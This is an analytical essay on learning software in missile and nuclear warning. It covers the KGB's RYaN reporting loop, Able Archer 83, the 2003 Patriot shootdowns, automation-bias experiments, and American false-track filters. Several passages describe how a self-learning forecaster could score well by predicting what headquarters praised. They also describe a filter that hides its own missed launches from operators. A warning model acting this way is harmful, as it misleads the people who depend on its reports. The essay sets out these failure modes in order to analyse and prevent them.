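The KGB's political officers in London did not believe that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still sent what Moscow had asked for. They reported a story about a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on Moscow's list. In March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That month the station also sent Moscow a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports usually did not name specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken the story for secret intelligence.

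The Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and the reports worried them further. Contrary evidence did little to break the cycle. The KGB had good sources inside NATO headquarters and knew that the alliance's crisis procedures were meant to give warning of a Soviet attack. According to Fischer, the KGB declared that NATO could use the same procedures to prepare its own attack.

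A self-learning forecaster could develop this fault too, perhaps faster. Suppose engineers train it on agents' reports and use headquarters' ratings as the labels. The blood-donor report becomes an example of a useful warning. The software then gives blood drives more weight and requests more reports about them, and the reports agents send back add more such examples to the next round of training. Its measured accuracy might even improve, because it would get better at predicting which reports headquarters rated highly. Someone would have to count how often blood drives take place in ordinary years to find out whether they are related to war.

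Some officials in the system were skeptical. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed the danger of misleading indicators with Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, later dismissed RYaN as "a sort of window dressing" that mostly produced regular reports that no attack was coming. If he was right, these reports should have weakened the cycle. Gordievsky's testimony comes from one station, whose officers may have been unusually eager to please or unusually bored.

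### Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, from November 7 to 11, 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm. That year headquarters tested new procedures and simulated every stage of alert, starting from normal readiness, whereas in earlier versions the imaginary forces had been on general alert throughout. Soviet exercises had long assumed that NATO would use a large manoeuvre as cover for a surprise attack.

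The Board describes a larger Soviet reaction than previous exercises had provoked. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and units suspended other flying from November 4 to 10, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram to KGB stations on November 8 or 9 that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Soviet forces returned to normal on November 11.

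American analysts disagreed about what this meant. In two 1984 estimates, the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board found these estimates overconfident and thought the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which campaigned for twelve years for the review's release, concludes from it that the war scare was real, but also quotes a description of the debate as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

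Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. Fischer accepts that Soviet leaders were afraid but doubts that they expected an attack at any moment. He cites a private conversation in 1981 in which Andropov said the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that he did not think the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

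Much of the evidence fits both views. Leaders who think an attack is unlikely can still be frightened enough to arm aircraft as insurance. The Board admitted it could not easily judge how deep the Soviet concern went, and American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilization. The documents that could settle the question are missing, including the text of Gordievsky's telegram and any RYaN report from that month. RYaN's part in the alert is also uncertain. Some military preparations began on October 20, so the November telegram cannot have prompted them.

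The American officers in charge of Able Archer had evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert, and they did nothing in response. The Board thought this reduced the danger, but added that the officers had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what such Soviet behaviour might mean.

### "Left of launch"

Missile defence planners draw an attack as a timeline that runs from left to right, so "left of launch" means stopping a missile before it takes off. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes on launchers. Each requires judging that the missile would otherwise be fired, which has revived interest in forecasting.

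The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the phrase "left of launch" to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, which called for "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense". Five years later, a missile defence review under President Donald Trump went further. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the review made attacks on missiles before launch a third part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and protective measures.

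The New Republic bases the link to AI on contracts and public statements; the passages it quotes from these documents do not mention AI. The Air Force gave the software company Rhombus Power a $200 million contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", and the company reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client it has not named. The magazine infers from this that the software may already have left-of-launch uses. That is possible, but its evidence does not show that anyone has connected a forecasting model to American nuclear forces.

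Rhombus reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate and about 7,000 were wrong, but these totals don't show how well the software predicts rare events. The company also says it helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it could have been mistaken for it. If this is true, it is a good argument for forecasting, because the software gave people a reason not to react.

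Participants in SIPRI workshops in 2020 found it hard to believe that a government would attack because of a forecast. They expected leaders to wait for tangible evidence, such as a detected launch. Rautenbach replies that leaders may lose patience in a crisis or come to trust the software too much, and that waiting for a launch would defeat the purpose of predicting one. His last point goes too far, because a government could use a forecast to open talks or protect its forces without attacking anyone. But the participants' reassurance applies only to the decision to launch. A government would probably demand much less evidence before dispersing bombers, and the other side might see the dispersal as a threat.

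### A toy model of two sides reacting

A simple model shows how such reactions can add up. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real government. Let x be State A's level of alert above normal, and y State B's. A false forecast raises A's alert by 10. After that, A adds a units for every unit of B's alert, and B adds b units for every unit of A's:

x = 10 + ay

y = bx

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 10/(1 − ab) if ab is less than 1. If a and b are both 0.8, B first responds to A's 10 with 8. A then rises to 16.4, B to about 13, and A to about 20. Each increase is smaller than the last, and A settles at about 28.

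| Response of each side | Where A settles | Where B settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 47 |
| 0.95 | 103 | 97 |
| 1.1 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If both sides respond at 1.1, each increase is larger than the last. A's alert level rises from 10 to 22, 37 and then 54, and never settles. Real forces have a highest state of readiness, so in practice both sides would end up there. Small changes in how strongly the sides respond matter most near 1. In the table, going from 0.8 to 0.9 nearly doubles A's final alert level.

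Whether the alerts settle depends only on the product of the two sides' responses, so one side can stop the spiral alone. If A responds at 1.1 and B at 0.5, A's alert level settles at about 22. If B does not respond at all, A's level stays at 10. The officers running Able Archer in effect set B's response to zero.

Learning could change a and b during the crisis. Suppose B normally raises its alert after one in 20 bursts of its radio traffic. A's software begins to recommend an alert after every burst, and B, seeing A's forces move, raises its own alert half the time. In the new data, B raises its alert after at least ten bursts in 20. A system that retrains on these data will estimate that a burst is about ten times as likely to precede an alert as before. It may then recommend a stronger response, which could raise a from 0.8 to 1.1. Engineers who checked the system's forecasts would find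 them more accurate, because B really was raising its alert more often.

Engineers could record A's own alerts and train the software to separate B's reactions to them from moves that B initiates. But if A goes on alert after every burst, there are no cases without an alert to compare. Medical researchers solve this problem by withholding a treatment from some patients at random, but no government is likely to ignore warnings at random. It would be safer to freeze the model during a crisis and limit how far forces can raise their alert without a leader's decision.

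If engineers trained the software to predict attacks instead of alerts, years without an attack would lower its response. Similarly, the Board thought that the war scare in Moscow faded in late 1984 partly because the attack that Soviet leaders had expected for more than two years had not come. The KGB's RYaN reports continued until at least April 1989.

Leaders can also ask the other side what it is doing. President Ronald Reagan considered the signs of Soviet alarm that American intelligence had collected and wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us & think we are a threat", according to the National Security Archive (2013). He wanted to discuss it with them in person.

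## Patriot's errors in 2003 and the limits of human checking

In 2003, American air-defence crews in Iraq and Kuwait shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had at most about a minute to decide and little information beyond what was on their own screens. By contrast, the officers who caught NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 had several minutes and could compare data from different sensors.

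The crews operated Patriot, which consists of a radar, a truck-mounted control station and several missile launchers. Its computer classifies the objects the radar tracks, using rules that engineers wrote by hand. The shootdowns are therefore evidence about people supervising automation, not about software that learns. They are relevant to nuclear warning because governments that promise to keep humans in control rely on the same kind of supervision.

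Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an American missile-defence system of the 1970s that was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. He thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates lower down, where the radar picture is more cluttered and ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and an Army investigator told him after the 2003 war that he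 had predicted everything that went wrong.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered models from around the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

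One criterion was the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Military aircraft carry a transponder that replies to coded radio signals from the ground, a system called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

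The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The British summary does not name the engagement mode, though Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using the automatic mode at the time. The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but this means the crew was isolated, not that the missile fired itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

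American investigators concluded that the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. They found no negligence and said the crew had fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also blamed the transponder, along with the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing equipment, the aircraft's route and the crew's training. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. If the British board was right, repairing transponders would not have been enough, because a crew could follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

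### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made the launchers ready again.

Shortly after midnight on April 2, a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the same track and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", according to a US Central Command summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). An officer at the command centre then ordered the launchers brought to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know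 or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. Patriot fired at once and destroyed an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The accounts disagree about what the crews had seen. According to Central Command's summary, they mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track where there was nothing. In that account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. The difference matters for prevention because better rules for telling aircraft from missiles would not remove a track created by interference. If the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was also much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed, as with the shared errors in the earlier example of two sensors and one model.

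*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from unnamed Army sources. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left before the shootdown. His sources say that a button would have displayed the target's speed, but that the missiles launched before anyone could check, with only "precious seconds" remaining before the predicted impact. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 in White's flight as a missile. Its officers, who were farther from the front and had more time, examined the data and held their fire despite orders to launch. These details need some caution, since the report gives two different labels for the Tornado, neither of which matches the British inquiry.

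An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Central Command decided against any discipline. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were clear successes, and the ninth was probably a success.

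Two of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same month, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Real threats were so rare, as they are in nuclear warning, that even a few mistakes made up a large share of the alarms.

The Board blamed weak data links between air-defence units and poor identification equipment, which had already failed in many exercises. It also criticised an operating procedure that was "largely automatic" and better suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.

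Hawley is less confident that requiring more human control would help. Patriot had long been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he writes that officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. An Army general described the crew's job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. People are bad at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens and then taking over within seconds.

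### Experiments on trust

Accidents show how supervision can fail, but measuring how people respond to a machine's advice requires experiments. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The samples were representative in seven countries, and in China and Russia they consisted of urban adults. Participants first identified a military target on their own, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Giving up a correct answer because the algorithm disagrees is automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite the algorithm's correct advice is algorithm aversion.

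People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI could therefore lead an operator to trust it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement, and their trust in the algorithm more closely matched how reliable its advice was. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this.

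The result is encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. The comparison group came from nine countries, so the two groups differed in nationality as well as training. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven percentage points on a single yes-or-no question. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. The cadets had also not spent months working with a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine's accuracy was consistently high than when it varied.

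Training can also increase automation bias, as it did for the Patriot crews. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias.

In a nuclear exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, the players tended to trust machines too little. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the tabletop game, in which players advised the leader of a fictional country during a four-state crisis. Over several rounds, AI tools combined the country's data, supported its decisions and helped to choose targets, and an adversary attacked the decision tools.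 The players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. They worried about poisoned data and wanted to know how accurate the tools were and how they had been tested. Some pointed out that leaders may overestimate human intelligence reports too.

The exercise did not measure how large this difference in confidence was. Technical AI researchers took part and asked many of the hard questions, and Wehsener and colleagues think the results would have been very different without them. The players were also using the tools for the first time, whereas the Patriot crews belonged to an army that had relied on automatic mode since 1991. The two cases are compatible with Johnson's view that people are slow to trust a machine but trust it more as its record grows. Some players were already willing to leave the tools on during the crisis to see how well they performed, which could start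 such a record.

### Too much trust and too little

People can also die when operators distrust a computer that is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code while members of the crew reported a descending fighter. In either version, the crew would have done better to trust the computer's data.

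Excessive caution can also disable a defence. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

Accurate software is hard to supervise. Suppose that a program classifies 10,000 objects and gets 100 wrong, and that a human operator who reviews every classification catches some of the errors but also overrules some correct answers.

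| Software errors the operator catches | Correct answers the operator overrules | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 |
| Half | 1 in 1,000 | 60 |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 100 |
| Half | 1 in 100 | 149 |
| Nine in ten | 1 in 100 | 109 |

In the last row, the operator catches 90 of the 100 errors but introduces 99 new ones, so the review makes the results slightly worse. As the software becomes more accurate, the operator has to be more selective about overruling it.

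The table counts all errors equally, but in nuclear warning their consequences differ greatly. If an officer rejects a real warning, the country loses the chance to launch before impact but can still retaliate with whatever survives, whereas leaders who accept a false warning may start a nuclear war. A government with submarines that can survive an attack can therefore tolerate an officer who doubts too much. One that relies on missiles in silos has more reason to train its officers to trust the system, as the Army trained its Patriot crews.

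### What a human check needs

A person can check a warning only if there is time. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 had the same kind of equipment as the one that killed White, and according to Riggs's sources the extra time let its officers look at the flight data. A nuclear warning usually allows minutes instead of seconds, but several people have to share them, and the software may use them up. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, lists shorter decision time among the risks of AI and longer decision time among its possible benefits. The outcome depends partly on whether commanders use the minutes AI saves to check the warning or to act sooner.

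In conventional war, militaries have often chosen to act sooner. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that in the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, to give commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) uses a strike that hit a primary school in Minab on February 28, leaving over 150 dead, to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. But the use of AI to find targets in that war does not show that software selected the school or that someone failed to check its output, and without such evidence the strike cannot count as a case of automation bias.

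The person checking a system also needs evidence from outside it. The battery could have identified the Tornado with an unencrypted code, which it had not loaded, or through a headquarters, which it could barely reach. In the F/A-18 case, what seemed to be ample confirmation came from other parts of the same system.

Operators need to know how often the system is wrong and what its mistakes look like. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Crews in Kuwait then saw false tracks too. The manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce them, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones. Riggs's sources say that none of the battalion's data recorders was working when White died, which made the error harder to study. Hawley recommends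 training on difficult cases so crews learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

Finally, the person must be allowed to refuse. Like Petrov in 1983, the officers who held their fire on the second F/A-18 went against what was expected of them. The next day, Riggs's sources say, the battery that had shot down White lost contact with the command centre, and its screen showed fifteen missiles at once. Its officers had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The officers' doubt was justified this time, but it came from White's death the day before rather than from a known error rate, and it might have been just as strong if the missiles had been real.

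### When the system keeps changing

Patriot's rules did not change from night to night, so its crews could in principle have learned its weaknesses. Hawley writes that users of any newly automated system should expect a period of debugging and calibration while they find out what it can do. Each time developers retrain a learning system, another such period begins, and operators may not notice any difference on their screens.

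Changing a system can make much of its track record a poor guide to its current error rate. If a system has produced n answers without an error under the same conditions, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its plausible error rate at about 3/n. After 3,000 correct answers, the operators can be fairly confident that it errs less than once in 1,000. But if engineers retrain it after every 300 answers, the operators will still remember 3,000 correct answers, though no more than 300 of them came from the current version. On that evidence alone, the error rate could be as high as one in 100.

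This overstates the loss, because a retrained model usually resembles its predecessor, so the older record is still partly informative. How informative it is depends on what changed, which an operator cannot see. Retraining can also change the kind of mistakes a model makes even if its overall error rate stays the same. Riggs's sources say that the track on the night White died did not resemble any false track the crew had seen before. Crews who learn to recognise one version's mistakes may be less suspicious of a new kind.

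Operators can make this worse if the system learns from their decisions, because warnings they accept without checking will raise its recorded accuracy. Praise from headquarters could have misled a self-learning version of RYaN in much the same way.

If a system is retrained periodically, engineers can limit these problems by running the same recorded alarms through the old and new versions and showing operators every case where the results differ. Operators could then practise on those cases before the new version enters service. This would not work for a system that learns continuously, because it would have changed again by the time they finished practising.

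## Machine learning in American missile warning

The software that sorts American missile-warning data is due to change at least once a year, and its developer says it contains machine learning. Most public information about it comes from press releases, trade journals and a call for bids, which reveal more about what officials want than about what the warning centres are using.

### A filter for false missile tracks

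The satellites that look for missile launches mostly detect other things. Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). That works out at about 78,000 possible events a year, of which about 65 are real. These false alarms are therefore much more routine than the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

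In 2022 a team at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, won $3 million in an internal competition for a plan to filter out false tracks with a trained model. Northrop Grumman, a defence company, developed the software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of American warning satellites. The software classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, such as speed and altitude. In a trial with more than 100,000 tracks, the team found that the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. At that rate, operators would receive a little over 40 tracks a day instead of about 210.

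It is unclear what happens to the tracks the software rejects. Sodders writes that the aim was to show operators fewer false events. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still present a track that did not seem like a real missile, for a person to judge. Both could be accurate if the software hides the obvious false tracks and passes on the doubtful ones, in which case operators could correct its mistakes only on the tracks they were shown.

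The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by the end of March 2025, and Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would begin that year. There is no public confirmation that it did. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* lists the software but gives no date for its entry into service. In November 2026, Agahi said only that the company had been developing it in 2024.

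### New software in Colorado

The evidence of use is stronger for a different program, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), which is the Space Force's new ground system for controlling warning satellites and processing their data. Space Operations Command announced that on September 23, 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations.

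The developer, SciTec (2025), says the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system more sensitive, so it can detect fainter threats sooner and track them for longer. Space Systems Command's announcement also mentions faster detection and longer tracking, but not AI. The two accounts are compatible, and a company has more reason than its customer to advertise AI. They suggest that some learned software already processes American warning data, but do not show which decisions it influences. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* likewise states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, but does not name a system.

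Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so he thought operators would need machine learning to sort them. If engineers use one learned program to find fainter signals and another to discard false ones, an update to the first can change the data that the second receives.

FORGE will become more important to nuclear warning if it stays on schedule. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* reports that by early 2027 it should support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which has a round-the-clock "no-fail" mission. The system processes data centrally, and officials want to add readings from ground radars, including those that track intercontinental missiles. A colonel in charge of the program said operators could then match a satellite detection with radar data. This should improve tracking, but if the same learned software processes both feeds, a radar confirmation could become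 weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of two sensors sharing one model.

### Strategic Command's plans

Strategic Command directs American nuclear forces. In 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said it was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernize nuclear command, control and communications. He argued that AI would help commanders make better decisions and combine nuclear and conventional operations, but he also wanted research into how it might unintentionally affect nuclear decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* quotes his call for "a human decision in the loop".

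Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has also promoted AI. He said that the first nation to harness it responsibly for sensing, planning, and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He added that integrating AI should preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that he told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems, among other things, while it modernized NC3.

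These statements describe plans and do not show that Strategic Command uses a learning system to assess an attack. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials say that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. But Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in sensors and supporting systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A president could therefore make the decision and still base it on a machine-learning system's mistake.

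Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the integration of AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, though it was still making progress on uses such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack.

Their judgement does not rule out the use of machine learning in missile warning. FORGE also serves missile defence and conventional war, so the Pentagon can buy it without treating it as a nuclear AI project. Machine learning may therefore enter nuclear warning through programs that officials justify mainly on other grounds.

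### The September 2026 call

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited bids for another system of this kind in September 2026. The invitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, describes software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would also update its models of weapons' performance in real time.

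The Unit wants alerts with confidence scores that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". A human on the loop watches and can intervene but does not have to approve each step, while an automated workflow proceeds without waiting for anyone. The call does not mention nuclear launch decisions. An automated workflow could simply point a second sensor at a new object, or it could involve more consequential parts of command and control.

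*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where operators must quickly decide which targets to engage with scarce interceptors. The speed requirement fits that purpose better than nuclear warning, because cutting the delay from five seconds to two could help a crew trying to intercept a missile but would barely help a president who has ten minutes to decide.

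The call allows a self-learning system but does not clearly require one. It lists automated retraining as a feature that would make a bid more attractive, not as an essential one. The main description includes real-time updating, but this need not involve retraining. A program could use an ordinary statistical formula to revise its estimate of a missile's range after each test.

The deadline for bids was September 24, and no award is publicly known. In November, Agahi still described the project as an announced plan. The Unit can award a production contract without another competition if it chooses a supplier and the prototype succeeds.

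### When a crisis changes the data

A warning system that kept learning while in operation could develop several faults known from civilian machine learning. No such fault in missile warning has become public, so the examples below combine Sodders's totals with invented numbers.

Distribution shift is especially dangerous in a crisis, which can change both how often missiles fly and what they look like. A faint track might have features that are 100 times as common among real missiles as among false tracks. In normal times there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, so the odds that this track is a missile are 100 to 1,200, a probability of about 8%. During a regional war there might be only 12 false tracks for every real one, which would raise the odds to 100 to 12 and the probability to about 89%.

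A frozen model trained in normal times would still give the track a score of about 8% during the war, and might discard a real missile. A model that learned in use would raise its scores as launches accumulated, but it might raise them everywhere, not only in the region at war. After weeks of missile fire in the Middle East, it could give a high score to a flash of sunlight over a Russian missile field.

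Engineers can limit this by having the software report only the strength of the evidence, 100 to 1 in this example, and leaving people to judge how likely a launch in each region was before the evidence arrived. But people also misjudge that likelihood. Leaders who expect an attack, as the KGB's leadership did during RYaN, would conclude from the same faint evidence that a launch was highly probable.

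Missiles also change. Russia and China are developing hypersonic weapons, some of which glide and manoeuvre, so their paths differ from those of ordinary ballistic missiles. A common safeguard is a second program that measures how much a track differs from anything in the training data and refers unfamiliar ones to a person. This works while unfamiliar tracks are rare, but in a large attack the operators might receive hundreds at once. The safeguard would also miss a false attack made of familiar-looking missiles, such as the simulated one that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979.

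### What an update can erase

Engineers have to update a warning model when militaries introduce new missiles. Stengel said that Northrop Grumman would add new weapons to its software's training. But training on new examples can damage what the model learned from old ones, because both depend on the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A model with a single parameter θ illustrates how training on new data can worsen performance on old data. Its loss is (θ − 1)² on an old missile type and (θ − 3)² on a new one, so it handles the old type perfectly when θ is 1. If engineers start there and train only on the new type with a step size of 0.25, the training rule from the first section moves θ to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75. The loss on the new type falls from 4 to about 0.06, while the loss on the old type rises from 0 to about 3.1, an increase that engineers can't detect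 from the new data alone.

Engineers usually remedy this with replay, which mixes old recordings into each round of training. If both types had equal weight, θ would settle at 2, with a loss of 1 on each. Real models have many more parameters and can often learn both types well, but they still need examples of both. Engineers should also test each new version on every missile type in their archive.

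A system that learned from whatever its sensors detected would be especially prone to forgetting. Its recent data could be mostly short-range missile launches from a current war, with few launches from submarines. Replaying old data during training can preserve only what someone has recorded, and old recordings may not match what a newer satellite would see. If the system learned a skill from simulated attacks, engineers would have to replay those simulations too, including their errors.

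### Learning from its own answers

A filter that hides false tracks from operators can also hide its own mistakes. If it rejects the track of a new, dim missile, no operator sees the track, and the archive records it as false. The next retraining treats that record as correct, which makes the filter more likely to reject the next missile of that type. The missed launch doesn't lower the filter's measured accuracy because it is never counted as an error.

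The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to feed the results of its analysis into "training models". That would be useful if someone verified the results first, but the call does not explain how.

Random checks are one remedy, but they are inefficient when mistakes are rare. A filter that removed 80% of the false tracks would reject about 62,000 tracks a year. If two real launches were among them and operators reviewed a random 1% of the rejected tracks, they would have only a 2% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing half would raise the chance to 75%, but operators would have to look at another 31,000 tracks a year.

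It is better to get the correct answers from outside the model. Radars detect many launches, governments announce some, and missiles leave wreckage. Engineers could keep each track out of the training data until such evidence showed what it was. This would keep many of the model's own mistakes out of its training, but evidence that takes days to arrive cannot help it learn during a crisis that lasts hours. Some launches might also leave no other public or military record.

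### Overconfident scores

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. Of all tracks with a score of 90%, about 90% should be real missiles.

Training can push scores too high. For a real missile, a common loss is −ln(p), where p is the model's score for "missile". The loss is about 0.105 at a score of 0.9 and about 0.001 at 0.999, so training favors the higher score even though both classify the missile correctly. A large model can keep raising its scores on examples it has seen, then give similarly extreme scores to new tracks that it classifies less accurately.

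Engineers can correct this with temperature scaling. Before the model turns its internal value z into a probability, they divide z by a number T:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

For z = 6.9, the uncorrected score is about 99.9%. With T = 3, it falls to about 91%. Engineers choose T by comparing scores with correct answers on tracks left out of the training data.

The correction works only while new tracks resemble the tracks used to choose T. A value chosen in a quiet year may leave the scores far too high when jamming or damage degrades the sensors, and engineers need to choose T again whenever the model changes. High scores are also difficult to check. If a model gives 1,000 tracks a score of 99.9%, it should be wrong about only one of them, so a few dozen real launches cannot show whether the score is accurate.

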